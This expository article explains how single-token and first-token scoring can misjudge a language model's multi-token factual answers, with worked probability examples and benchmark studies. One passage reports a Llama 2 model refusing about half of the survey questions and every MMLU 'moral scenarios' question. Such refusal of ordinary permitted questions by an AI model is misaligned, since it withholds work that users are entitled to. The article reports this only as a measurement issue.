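# What single-token factual tests miss about how language models commit to multi-token answers

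## How language models write answers, and why tests look at one token

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Developers train it by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts a very large body of text well. The parameters come to hold facts as well as grammar. Since about 2019, researchers have tried to measure how much factual information models hold, mostly with closed-book questions, which a model must answer without documents or a search tool.

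Models read and write in tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a single character. Many factual tests are single-token tests, which either use only questions with one-token answers or score only the first token of a longer answer. Most answers that people want, such as full names, dates and titles, are several tokens long. Whether one token is enough to judge such an answer depends on how a model produces text.

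### From question to text

A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the question into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands of entries or more. Each family of models has its own tokenizer, so a name that is one token for one model may be three for another. A space before a letter can also change the token. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of how software scores multiple-choice questions, reports that in the vocabulary of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, the letter "D" is entry 35, while "D" with a space before it is entry 423.

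The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the vector at every position, drawing on the other positions that the model can see. The vector at one position after a given layer is a hidden state. After the last layer the model converts the hidden state at the final position into one score, a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits z into probabilities:

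p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If only three tokens were possible, with logits of 3, 2 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. These probabilities are the next-token distribution, and running the layers once to compute them is called a forward pass.

To write, the model needs a rule for picking a token from the distribution. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after some adjustment: a temperature setting divides the logits by a constant, so that values below 1 favour the leading tokens, and a top-p setting discards the unlikely tail. Either way, the software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a marker that ends the reply. Each token therefore depends on all the tokens before it, and the probability of a complete answer, its sequence probability,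 is a product:

P(answer | question) = p(t_1 | question) × p(t_2 | question, t_1) × … × p(t_n | question, t_1, …, t_(n−1))

If each token in a four-token answer has a conditional probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.66. A single-token test of that answer measures only the first token's probability, 0.9.

The first token a model writes also depends on its training. A base model has learned only to continue text. It will probably continue "The capital of Australia is" with a name, but it may follow a bare question with another question, as in a quiz sheet. An instruction-tuned model has had further training on requests and suitable replies, and its software wraps each question in a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Such a model may open with the answer, with "The capital is", or with a page of reasoning.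 In the last two cases, the tester can learn little about the answer from the first token.

This research often uses four more tools. Entropy, H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), measures how spread out a next-token distribution is. It is zero when one token has all the probability, about 1.03 bits in the three-token example above, and 1.58 bits, the maximum for three tokens, when all three are equally likely. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states to predict some property, such as whether the answer that follows will be correct. A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains the information, but not that the model uses it. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score, such as a probe's output, separates correct answers from incorrect ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score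 than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Prefilling means placing one or more tokens at the beginning of the model's reply and letting the model continue from there.

### LAMA and the one-token blank

The convention of testing a single token comes mainly from LAMA, a benchmark of fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "Dante was born in ___". *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA and counted a model as knowing a fact if it could predict the missing word. The strongest model tested was BERT, a masked language model, which predicts a hidden token from the words on both sides of it. Because each gap holds one token, LAMA kept only facts whose answers were one token long.

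The restriction shaped the whole data set. Petroni and colleagues dropped two of the five relations in one of their sources because the answers were mainly longer than a token. From SQuAD, a popular set of reading-comprehension questions, they took 305 with one-token answers. They compared six models with different vocabularies, and to make the contest fair they let every model rank only the roughly 21,000 tokens that all the vocabularies shared. Even DrQA, a conventional question-answering system that served as a baseline, could return only one-token answers. On the largest part of the test, some 34,000 facts from the database Wikidata, the larger version of BERT ranked the gold answer first 32.3% of the time. (The gold answer is the one that a data set counts as correct, along with any accepted aliases.)

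The LAMA paper limits answers to one token because generating several requires choices about search width, length correction and repetition penalties, and these choices "obscure the knowledge we are trying to measure". Multi-token generation from models like BERT was also unsolved at the time, and the paper leaves longer answers as an open challenge. Even with one-token answers, a spelling difference can count as an error. When asked which party the politician Gordon Scholes belonged to, BERT ranked "Labour" first and "Labor", the gold answer, fifth, which LAMA scored as a miss.

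A year later, Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020) lifted the restriction in *X-FACTR*. They wrote prompts in 23 languages for 46 relations, sampled facts in proportion to how often they occur in text, and accepted any valid answer under any alias listed in Wikidata. More than 75% of the facts in their underlying database had multi-token answers, such as "United States". In other languages, even everyday concepts can take more than one token, and *Common Sense Beyond English* (2021) gives the Chinese word for "library" as an example.

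To get longer answers from masked models, Jiang and colleagues tried prompts with one blank, then two, and so on up to five or ten. They had the model fill in each version and kept the one with the highest confidence. The simplest method is to fill all the blanks at once, but the model then predicts each token independently of the others. They illustrate the result with "Barack Obama is a United of president by profession". They also tried filling the blanks one at a time, from left to right or starting with the most confident prediction, and then revising the tokens the model was least confident about.

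With the simplest decoding method, a multilingual version of BERT got 22.4% of one-token English facts right and 5.6% of longer ones. This gap depends on the decoding method, so it shouldn't be read as a gap in knowledge. With no change to the model, the most elaborate method raised the multi-token score to 11.1% but lowered the one-token score to 9.3%, because it favored longer phrases. For example, it completed "Enrique Iglesias used to communicate in" with "his own words", where the simplest method gave "Spanish". Telling the model how many blanks to fill raised accuracy by a relative 75% on average across languages. These results justify the LAMA paper's concern about decoding settings, since changing the method roughly doubled one score and more than halved the other.

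Most of this trouble is specific to masked models. A left-to-right model, the kind behind nearly all current chat systems, writes one token at a time and determines where the answer ends. Jiang and colleagues already called multi-token prediction straightforward for such models. The field's move to left-to-right models therefore largely removed the technical reason for testing only one-token answers, but the practice continued. *Knowledge-Aware Language Model Pretraining* (2020) describes LAMA being applied to left-to-right models by using only sentences whose blank comes at the end, still with one-token answers. *Prompting as Probing* (2022) found that most existing approaches tested only entities with one-token names. *BEAR* (2024), a benchmark that allows longer answers for both kinds of model, describes LAMA as still widely used for "inexpensive evaluation". Other successors to LAMA relaxed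 a different limit. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, focused on how questions are worded and built a descendant of LAMA with a large variety of prompts.

### What one token saves

The most obvious advantage of single-token tests is that they take less work to run. Each question needs one forward pass, and the result is a number the model computes in that pass. A written reply needs a forward pass for every token, and then a person or an automated grader has to decide whether the reply is right.

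That decision is harder than it looks. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) had an automatic grader, a language model with written instructions, grade the same replies ten times at a high temperature, then read the cases where its verdicts disagreed most. The verdicts varied for replies that added correct but unrequested detail, gave approximate numbers (180 stars per hour where the gold answer was 200), or claimed the information did not exist. They rewrote the instructions and gave numerical answers an explicit acceptable range. Reading a token's probability avoids this work. *Mind the Gap* describes the same problem in multiple-choice tests. If testers don't read the probability of a letter, they have to generate a reply and use a second model to extract the choice, which is expensive and gives results that depend on the second model.

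Single-token tests also avoid the problem of comparing answers of different lengths. Software can score a longer answer without generating it by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. Each extra token normally lowers the total, so the sum favours short options over long ones, as EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* explains. There are several corrections, such as dividing by the number of tokens, but they can rank different options first.

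Single-token answers are convenient for researchers who study a model's internals, mainly because they leave only one quantity to track. To find which layers contribute to "Paris", a researcher can alter each layer and measure how the token's logit changes. A three-token answer has three distributions to track, one at each position, and the second and third depend on the earlier tokens in the answer.

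### Where the convention survives

Multiple-choice testing is the largest area where single-token tests are still used. The prompt lists the options and ends with "Answer:", and the software picks whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest next-token probability. *Mind the Gap* described this in 2025 as a widely used convention, including for MMLU, a standard examination with questions from 57 fields. Because the full text of each answer is already in the prompt, the test measures whether the model can choose the right answer, but not whether it could have produced it.

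Evaluation packages differ in whether they score a model's probabilities or its written answer. NVIDIA's documentation page *Log-Probability Evaluation* describes a mode that scores tasks from probabilities, and lists a truthfulness test among the mode's factual tasks. Such a mode scores a single token when the options are letters, but may add up the log-probabilities of every token when the options are full sentences. EvalScope, another package, has the model reason step by step on MMLU and takes its choice from the letter on the last line. Scoring from probabilities also requires access to them. *Mind the Gap* tested only open models because commercial services do not release the logits of every possible next token.

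Studies that trace facts through a network have kept the stricter form of the convention. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) used causal tracing, which corrupts a model's input and then restores internal parts to see which ones bring back the answer. They measured the logit of the true answer minus the logit of a false one. For example, after "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", they subtracted the logit of "Milan" from the logit of "Virginia". Both answers had to be single tokens under the tokenizer of the model being tested.

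Lu and colleagues also required a clear initial preference for the true answer and a marked drop after the corruption. To find 256 usable facts for each model, they had to go through 390 for one and 581 for the other. The two models were therefore tested on different facts, which is one reason the researchers treat the results as separate case studies. They list multi-token answers and free generation among the things they did not evaluate.

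### Where tests grade the whole reply

Benchmarks that compare the factual accuracy of leading models mostly no longer follow the single-token convention. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions, when older sets such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions had become too easy. Haas and colleagues cut it to 1,000 questions after removing duplicates, doubtful answers and other unsuitable items. Typical gold answers are "June 24, 1896" and "University of Massachusetts Amherst". *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes another closed-book set, whose answers must be supported by Wikipedia and not change over time.

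In SimpleQA Verified, the model writes freely, and the grader marks the whole reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. A reply that mentions several candidates counts as an attempt only if the model settles on one. The headline score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, attempted only 35.5% of the questions. It answered 19.2% of all questions and 54.1% of attempted questions correctly, for a score of 28.3. A single-token test would have recorded an answer to every question, even those the model declined, because some token always ranks first.

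### Two restrictions that fail differently

How many questions a test excludes by allowing only one-token answers depends on the tokenizer. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Tip of the Tongue* that only 9% to 15% of gold answers in three standard English question sets are one token long, depending on the model family.

A test that admits only single-token answers measures each of its facts fairly completely, apart from alternative wordings such as "Labour" and "Labor". Its weakness is that it includes countries and languages with common names but excludes most people, dates and works. The selection also changes with the tokenizer. A high score may therefore be a sound measure for the facts tested but weak evidence about the rest.

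Scoring only the first token of longer answers lets a test cover a representative set of facts, but on any one of them it can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. The grading instructions of SimpleQA Verified contain an example of each. The question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, and the gold answer is "Malia and Sasha". The reply "Malia" starts exactly as the gold answer does, but the grader must mark it incorrect. The reply "sasha and malia obama" is correct even though it starts with a different token.

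## What a first-token probability can and cannot show

Suppose a tester asks a model which Scottish thinker wrote *The Wealth of Nations*. The answer is Adam Smith, but David Hume and Adam Ferguson, two other Scottish thinkers of his time, are plausible wrong answers. The model gives the first token of its reply these invented probabilities: "Adam" 0.45, "David" 0.40, "The" 0.10, and everything else 0.05. After "Adam", it gives "Ferguson" 0.55 and "Smith" 0.40. After "David", it gives "Hume" 0.90. After "The", it gives the continuation "economist Adam Smith" 0.90. These later probabilities are also invented. For simplicity, every word is one token, every reply ends after the name, and no reply outside the table below is correct.

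| Complete reply | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| David Hume | 0.40 × 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Adam Ferguson | 0.45 × 0.55 | 0.2475 |
| Adam Smith | 0.45 × 0.40 | 0.18 |
| The economist Adam Smith | 0.10 × 0.90 | 0.09 |
| All other replies | | 0.1225 |

A tester who looks only at the first token would mark the model correct, because "Adam" is the most probable. But "Adam" leads only because it combines the probabilities of two people, Adam Smith and Adam Ferguson, and greedy decoding would write "Adam Ferguson". The most probable complete reply is "David Hume", at 0.36, while the two wordings of the correct answer, Smith, total 0.27. If the tester sampled many replies at temperature 1, about 27% would be correct.

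### The probability of a complete answer

The products in the table come from the chain rule of probability. By the definition of conditional probability, the chance that two events both happen is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. For the first two tokens of a reply to a question q, this means:

P(t_1, t_2 | q) = p(t_1 | q) × p(t_2 | q, t_1)

We can treat those two tokens as a single event and apply the definition again, which adds a factor for the third token, p(t_3 | q, t_1, t_2). Repeating this step through the last token gives the sequence probability.

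Strictly, this product is the probability that a reply begins with the answer. A reply that begins with "Adam Smith" could continue "and David Hume". To get the probability of a reply that consists of the answer alone, *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) includes one more factor, the probability that the end marker comes next:

P(answer alone | q) = p(t_1 | q) × … × p(t_n | q, t_1, …, t_(n−1)) × p(end | q, t_1, …, t_n)

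*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) gives the same formula for text made of characters and text made of tokens. In the Smith example the extra factor is 1, but many formulas for scoring test answers leave it out. The score for an answer such as "New York" then includes the probability of every reply that begins "New York Times".

Most answers also have several accepted surface forms. A reply can be only one of them, so their probabilities add up:

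P(correct | q) = Σ P(w | q), over all accepted forms w

For Smith, that is 0.18 + 0.09 = 0.27. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of sum in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* to score answers from a fixed set, such as yes and no. They note that the result depends on which wordings the researcher lists, so they do not treat it as a general measure of the model's belief.

Without the end-marker factor, the sum can count some replies twice. If a tester accepts both "Adam" and "Adam Smith", adding 0.45 and 0.18 gives 0.63, but only 45% of replies begin with "Adam". Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, prove that the total cannot exceed 1 if no accepted answer is the beginning of another. They replace any group of answers that share an opening with the opening itself, which is at least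 as probable as the whole group. Repeating this leaves only answers with different first tokens, whose probabilities add up to at most 1. One option is rarely the beginning of another in multiple-choice tests. They found this in at most 24 of 1,140 questions from MMLU, 5 of 500 from a test of common sense, and none of 500 from a science test.

### What first-token mass limits

First-token mass is a cheaper substitute for the full sum. The tester lists the accepted forms of the gold answer, collects the tokens that can begin them into a set S, and adds up the probabilities of those tokens:

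M = Σ p(v | q), over all tokens v in S

*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) uses this quantity to study wrong answers. If the list for the Smith question contains only "Adam Smith", M is 0.45.

The mass sets an upper limit on how often the model can answer correctly through the listed openings. Let C(v) be the probability that a reply turns out to be correct once it has begun with v. Then:

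P(correct through a listed opening) = Σ p(v | q) × C(v) ≤ Σ p(v | q) = M

The inequality holds because C(v) is a probability and can't exceed 1. The two sides are equal only if C(v) is 1 for every listed opening the model might use, meaning those openings always lead to a correct answer. In the example, C("Adam") is 0.40, so the probability that the model opens with "Adam" and answers correctly is 0.18, well below the mass of 0.45.

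First-token mass is therefore better at ruling out a correct answer than at confirming one. If the list of openings is complete and M is 0.02, the model will give a correct answer at most 2% of the time. If M is 0.90, the chance of a correct answer could be anything from 0 to 0.90, depending on the tokens that follow.

If the list of accepted first tokens is incomplete, their total probability no longer gives even an upper limit on how often the model answers correctly. Suppose the model begins with "The" 90% of the time and continues with "economist Adam Smith" in 90% of those replies. At least 81% of its replies would be correct, but the probability of "Adam" as the first token could be at most 0.10.

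Yeom and colleagues put both problems into one formula. They assume that the model has some degree of belief in each candidate answer before it writes a token, and they ask how far the mass can be from its belief in the gold answer. They prove that:

|M − belief| ≤ (1 − γ) + (K − 1) × ε

Here γ is the chance that the model uses a listed opening when it expresses the gold answer, ε is the highest such chance for any other answer, and K is the number of candidates. If γ is 0.98, ε is 0.001 and K is 10, the error is at most 0.029, so the mass is a good estimate.

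The Smith question is a much worse case. If belief means the probability of eventually naming Smith, γ is 0.18 / 0.27, or about 0.67. Every reply that names Ferguson begins with "Adam", so ε is 1. With only the three named thinkers as candidates, the formula gives a limit of 2.33, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The actual error is 0.18. The formula is most useful for showing a tester what to check, because a longer list of aliases can raise γ but doesn't help with wrong answers that begin the same way as the right one.

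### Four separate faults

**Prefix ambiguity.** "Adam" begins both the right answer and a wrong one, so its probability does not show which person the model will name. The ambiguity can continue past the first token. Yeom and colleagues give the example of a model that writes "George Washington Carver", the agricultural scientist, when the answer is George Washington, the president. They acknowledge that a high first-token probability could reflect either belief in the right answer or commitment to a longer phrase that starts the same way. The only way to tell is to examine more of the answer.

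**Probability split across surface forms.** Smith has a total probability of 0.27, but no single wording has more than 0.18. The same split can occur at the first token. In an example from Yeom and colleagues, the answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral, and its openings, including "Saint" and "St", have a combined probability of about 0.50. Each is less likely than "Mos", which begins a different answer and has a probability of 0.31, so greedy decoding picks "Mos". Adding up the openings corrects the measurement but doesn't change what the model writes.

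Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition* and described its effect on multiple-choice tests. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When they replaced "USA" with the rare form "U.S. of A.", GPT-3 gave "Canada" the higher probability. Its knowledge of North America was the same, but the new options left out the names that held most of the probability for the right answer.

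Testers rarely know every synonym, but Wiegreffe and colleagues found a way to tell when the missing ones can't change which option wins. This is the case when the probability left over after adding up all the options is smaller than the gap between the top two. In their example, two options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35. The remaining 0.10 could not close the gap of 0.20 even if all of it belonged to synonyms of the second option.

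Passing this check rules out an effect from competition, but the check can also fail when competition had no effect. In the invented example, with "David Hume", "Adam Ferguson" and "Adam Smith" as the options, the check fails because the leftover (0.2125) is larger than the gap between the top two (0.1125). But only 0.09 of the leftover belongs to Smith, which is not enough to move him ahead of Hume.

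A reply may open with a word that is not part of the answer. "The" is weak evidence of whom the model will name, because it could equally begin "The philosopher David Hume". If the tester leaves "The" off the list of accepted first tokens, the test misses a third of the correct replies in the example. Including it raises the total probability on the list to 0.55, but on another question the added probability might belong mostly to wrong answers. When replies open this way, the tester has to find where the answer starts before measuring anything.

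**Several token sequences for one string.** A tokenizer always cuts a given text in the same way, but a model can produce that text from other pieces. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "sampler". A tokenizer might always cut it into "sam" and "pler", but "sa", "mp" and "ler" spell the same word. The true probability of a string is the sum of the probabilities of all such sequences, and their number grows exponentially with the length of the text. Computing the sum exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. *Spell Once, Summon Anywhere* (2018) had already described the problem and used the probability of the single best sequence instead.

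That approximation is usually good, because models train on text that the tokenizer has split in the standard way. In *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) estimated the full sums and found that ignoring the other sequences changed the log-likelihood by no more than 0.5% in most cases. For an answer with a log-probability of −10, a change of 0.5% would raise its probability by about 5%. The gap was larger for text with long, complex words, so rare names call for some caution. For more precision, researchers can restrict a model to standard sequences or convert it into a model over characters, both described in *Transducing Language Models* (2026).

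Adding the nonstandard token sequences to the list can make a first-token test worse. "Adam" could also start with the token "A", but so could "A philosopher named Hume". Adding "A" would therefore close a small gap in the list but create a larger ambiguity about which answer the token begins.

### Corrections for length and prior probability

Scoring the complete answer avoids the misleading first token but introduces a bias against long answers, because their scores multiply more probabilities together. There are also far more long strings than short ones, and all of them share a total probability of 1. Holtzman and colleagues mention another possible cause, that models leave a little too much probability on irrelevant tokens at every step. If that loss were 2% per token, a ten-token answer would lose about 18% of its probability.

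A low score for a long answer is correct if the tester wants to know how often the model will write exactly that text, but it becomes a problem when the tester uses it to compare two ideas and one takes more words to express.

The most common correction divides the log-probability by the number of tokens. Written as a probability, the result is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

score = (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n)^(1/n)

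*LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces knowledge from training data to model outputs, uses this formula to measure how strongly a model favors the gold answer. Other testers divide the log-probability by the number of characters. The two corrections rank the invented replies differently:

| Reply | Probability | Per-token score | Log-probability per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Hume | 0.36 | 0.60 | −0.102 |
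| Adam Ferguson | 0.2475 | 0.50 | −0.107 |
| Adam Smith | 0.18 | 0.42 | −0.171 |
| The economist Adam Smith | 0.09 | 0.55 | −0.100 |

The long wording for Smith has the lowest probability of the four replies. Per-token averaging ranks it second, and per-character averaging ranks it first. The per-token scores add up to more than 2, so they can't be the probabilities of four competing replies, and a score of 0.42 for "Adam Smith" does not mean the model will write it 42% of the time.

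Per-token averaging also depends on the tokenizer. If another model gave the replies the same probabilities but split "Ferguson" into two tokens, the score for "Adam Ferguson" would rise from 0.50 to 0.63, the cube root of 0.2475, and overtake "David Hume". *Beyond Metrics* (2024) raises this objection and notes that dividing by the length in bytes avoids it. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) found a real case in a grammar test. After the early stages of training, averaging always scored two-token singular verbs above their one-token plural forms, whichever was correct. The second piece of a word is often nearly certain given the first, so splitting a word tends to raise its average.

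Scores averaged by character also depend on arbitrary details. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, counts the space before the answer as part of its length. With that extra character, "David Hume" returns to first place in the example. The paper also reports that character averaging slightly improved some models' scores on a yes-or-no test because "yes" has one more letter than "no".

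Holtzman and colleagues proposed a correction for the answer's prior probability instead of its length. They divide the probability of an answer after the question by its probability after a neutral prompt from the same kind of task, such as "the answer is:". The logarithm of this ratio is a form of pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI = log [ P(answer | question) / P(answer | neutral prompt) ]

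A rare phrase such as "Whirlpool bath" has a low probability in both parts of the ratio, so its rarity largely cancels out. The ratio is also symmetrical, so it ranks the options by how probable each would make the question, which has the same wording for every option. Holtzman and colleagues demonstrated the difference with the sentence "The bar closed because". GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and a version with "3:30AM" about −20, although either is a good explanation. When they instead scored "the bar closed" after each explanation, both scores were about −12.

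But the ratio doesn't measure which answer is most likely. Suppose a neutral prompt gives "David Hume" a probability of 0.004, "Adam Smith" 0.001 and "Adam Ferguson" 0.0005, again with invented numbers. The ratios are then 90, 180 and 495. The correction moves Smith ahead of Hume, as a tester would hope, but puts Ferguson first because his name is the rarest. More generally, Wiegreffe and colleagues note that an answer that suits many questions has a high prior probability, and the ratio penalizes it for that.

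The two kinds of correction may be related. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the tokens in a tokenizer's vocabulary are roughly equally common, so the number of tokens in an answer roughly tracks its prior log-probability. Averaging would then partly correct for rarity too, but by dividing instead of subtracting.

Which correction is best, if any, depends on what the tester wants to learn. Gu and colleagues recommend PMI for three tests whose options contain unexpected phrases, character averaging for five others, and no correction where the options are single tokens or identical strings. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), a study of very small models, found that character averaging often did better than token averaging on two tests of common sense, but not in every setup. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026), Qian, Samuel and colleagues recommend character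 averaging for tracking a model's progress during training, but note that the scores are true probabilities only without any correction. Zhang and colleagues needed true probabilities, so they did not average.

### When one token is enough

A first-token test gives the exact probability of each answer if four conditions hold:

- The model can give only answers from a known, closed set.
- No two answers in the set share a first token.
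- The list of first tokens covers every accepted form of each answer, including variants in spelling, capitals and spacing.
- The reply begins with the answer itself.

The proof follows from the inequality above. If the set of answers is closed, the reply starts with the answer, and no two answers share an opening, then each first token can lead to only one answer, so C(v) is 1 for every opening of the gold answer. If the list of openings is also complete, no correct reply begins any other way, so the mass equals the probability of a correct answer.

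Multiple-choice questions with lettered options come close to meeting all four conditions. Gu and colleagues put a space before each letter in the list of options so that the letter is the same token there as in the answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that, given one solved example in this format, all six models put nearly 100% of their probability on the option letters. The first-token probability is then an almost exact measure of which letter the model will choose.

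Forcing a model to answer from a closed set, unlike using a set that is naturally closed, can change which answer is most probable. Software can do this by setting the probability of every disallowed token to zero at each step and scaling up the rest. If only "Adam Smith" and "David Hume" are allowed in the invented example, the first step becomes "Adam" 0.53 and "David" 0.47, and the surname follows automatically, so "Adam Smith" is the more probable answer. In the unrestricted model, "David Hume" is twice as probable as "Adam Smith", but the restriction in effect gives Ferguson's probability to Smith. Pohl and colleagues warn that restricting tokens step by step distorts a model's distribution in this way. The first-token test is therefore misleading about the original model, even though it is exact for the restricted one.

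Open questions can meet the conditions too, but small details easily break them. A question about the month in which the First World War ended has only twelve possible answers, and their names will usually have different first tokens. The model may still reply "11 November", which begins with a number, or "The war ended in November". A tester can check the candidates for shared first tokens with the tokenizer alone, but must read some complete replies to find out how the model begins its answers.

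## Benchmark experiments that change only the scoring method

The Smith example used invented probabilities. To find out how often first-token scores go wrong in practice, researchers give the same model the same questions and change only how they read the answer. Most of these experiments use multiple-choice questions with lettered options, where shared openings and split probability matter little. The scores differ because of smaller details, such as a space before the letter or a polite phrase at the start of the reply.

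### The space before the letter

The natural continuation of "Answer:" is a space and a letter, which tokenizers usually join into one token, different from the token for the letter alone. Software can therefore represent the same text with different tokens, either by ending the prompt with a space and scoring the letter alone, or by ending it at the colon and scoring the letter with its space.

The argument for scoring the plain letter is that it is the same token that labels the option in the list above. The argument for scoring the letter with its preceding space is that a tokenizer produces this form when it splits the whole string "Answer: D", so it is the form that mostly appeared in the model's training data. *Mind the Gap* found both conventions in published research, and even within a single evaluation package.

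The study compared the two methods in 15 models. On MMLU, scoring the letter with its space gave higher accuracy in every model, and the gain was statistically significant in 13. These are five of the results, in percent:

| Model | Accuracy, plain letter | Accuracy, letter with space | Calibration error, plain letter | Calibration error, letter with space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47 | 63.93 | 2.58 | 0.50 |
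| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93 | 83.24 | 1.10 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31 | 82.60 | 3.91 | 4.87 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.25 | 57.95 | 7.40 | 1.74 |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 57.43 | 57.77 | 20.34 | 20.36 |

The highest-scoring of the 15 models changes from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with the plain letter to Qwen 2.5 72B with the space included. The lead is less than a point in both cases, so the reversal mainly shows that small differences on a leaderboard mean little unless every model was scored the same way.

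Some differences on other tests were much larger. In the paper's full results, Qwen 2.5 72B rose from 63.3% to 75.0% on TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. The paper's text instead reports a gain of over 11 points for this model on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. The full results show a gain of only 1.3 points on that test, where the largest gain for any model was 9.6 points, for Gemma 3 4B.

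Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. Here, confidence is the probability of the chosen letter after the software scales the probabilities of all the letters to add up to 1. The researchers sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and compared average confidence with accuracy in each:

calibration error = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

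Suppose a model has 80% confidence on 100 questions and gets 70 right, and has 50% confidence on another 100 and gets 50 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 points and zero, so the error is their average, 5 points. Including the space lowered the error for most models, though not for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

A test with numbered options suggests that tokens cause the difference. Llama 3.1 has no single token for a space followed by "1", so both methods score the same token, and both gave 62.21%.

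The accuracy effect nearly disappears when the model reasons in writing first. Llama 3.1 8B then scored 69.64% with the plain letter and 70.11% with the space, which is not a significant difference. The reasoning has usually stated a conclusion, so the model only has to repeat its letter, which probably leads by a wide margin in either form. Calibration error still fell from 6.36 to 3.75.

The space also mattered little in a more recent experiment. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored three Qwen3 models on 240 reading-comprehension questions in *Scoring the Wrong Question*. Scoring the letter with or without the space gave the same choice on 96% to 98% of the questions.

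Adding a space can also invalidate a test. Guo and colleagues examined a prompt that asks a model to rate a text and ends in "Coherence:" with no space after the colon. Putting a space before each of the five possible ratings raised their total first-token probability in one Qwen3 model from about 0.00001 to 0.994. But all five ratings then began with the same space token, so the first-token score was the same for every text.

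### First-token choices and written choices

*Mind the Gap* began the instruction-tuned models' replies with "Answer:", so they could not open with anything else. Without this prefix, they often open with other text. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested six instruction-tuned models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. For each question, the researchers recorded the letter with the highest first-token probability, then let the model write its reply and used a classifier to extract the choice. The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the two choices differ.

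The experiments used MMLU and 414 survey questions about public issues, with each question asked ten times and the options in different orders. On the survey questions, the smallest Llama 2 model had a mismatch rate of up to 66%. Telling a model to start its answer with a single letter usually lowered the rate but did not eliminate mismatches.

Refusals caused some of the mismatches between first-token choices and written answers. The smallest Llama 2 model declined to answer up to about half the survey questions, but a first-token test still records a choice for each of them. The model also refused every MMLU question in the "moral scenarios" category, so its written answers scored zero there, while its first-token score looked ordinary.

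An example in the prompt could also distort the first-token score. When the instructions included a sample question with "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model's first-token choice was C about 85% of the time. The choices in its written answers were spread much more evenly.

In a sequel, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, added a model from Google's Gemma family and told every model to give only a single letter. The MMLU results, in percent, were:

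| Model | Mismatch rate | First-token accuracy | Written accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B-Inst | 56.8 | 30.2 | 50.8 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 51.4 | 34.9 | 43.1 |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 35.3 | 40.2 | 47.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Inst-0.2 | 10.2 | 53.2 | 53.6 |

Gemma's first-token score was close to the 25% expected from guessing, although its written answers were right about half the time. Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:", so the software was comparing answer letters when the model was about to write something else. Llama 2 always began with a space. Reading the third token for Gemma and the second for Llama 2 made the choices slightly more stable, but still less stable than the written answers.

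Mistral's two scores are almost identical, yet the two methods chose different options on about one question in ten. Each method got nearly the same number of questions right that the other got wrong. Similar totals therefore don't show that two methods agree on any particular fact, which matters when researchers use a test to sort facts into known and unknown.

Written choices were also more stable for every model except Mistral, for which the two methods were about equally stable. When "No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I don't know" were added to the options, the first-token choices of the Gemma and Llama 2 models changed on a large share of questions, in one case nearly 70%. Their written choices changed much less often.

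### Prefilled answer openings

The models in those two papers are now old, but many later ones also start their answers with something other than an option letter. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) tested eight instruction-tuned models on 14 benchmarks. On MMLU, the most probable first token was an option letter only 9.5% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 10.7% for Microsoft's Phi-4. For two Gemma models it was never an option letter, because they always began with "The".

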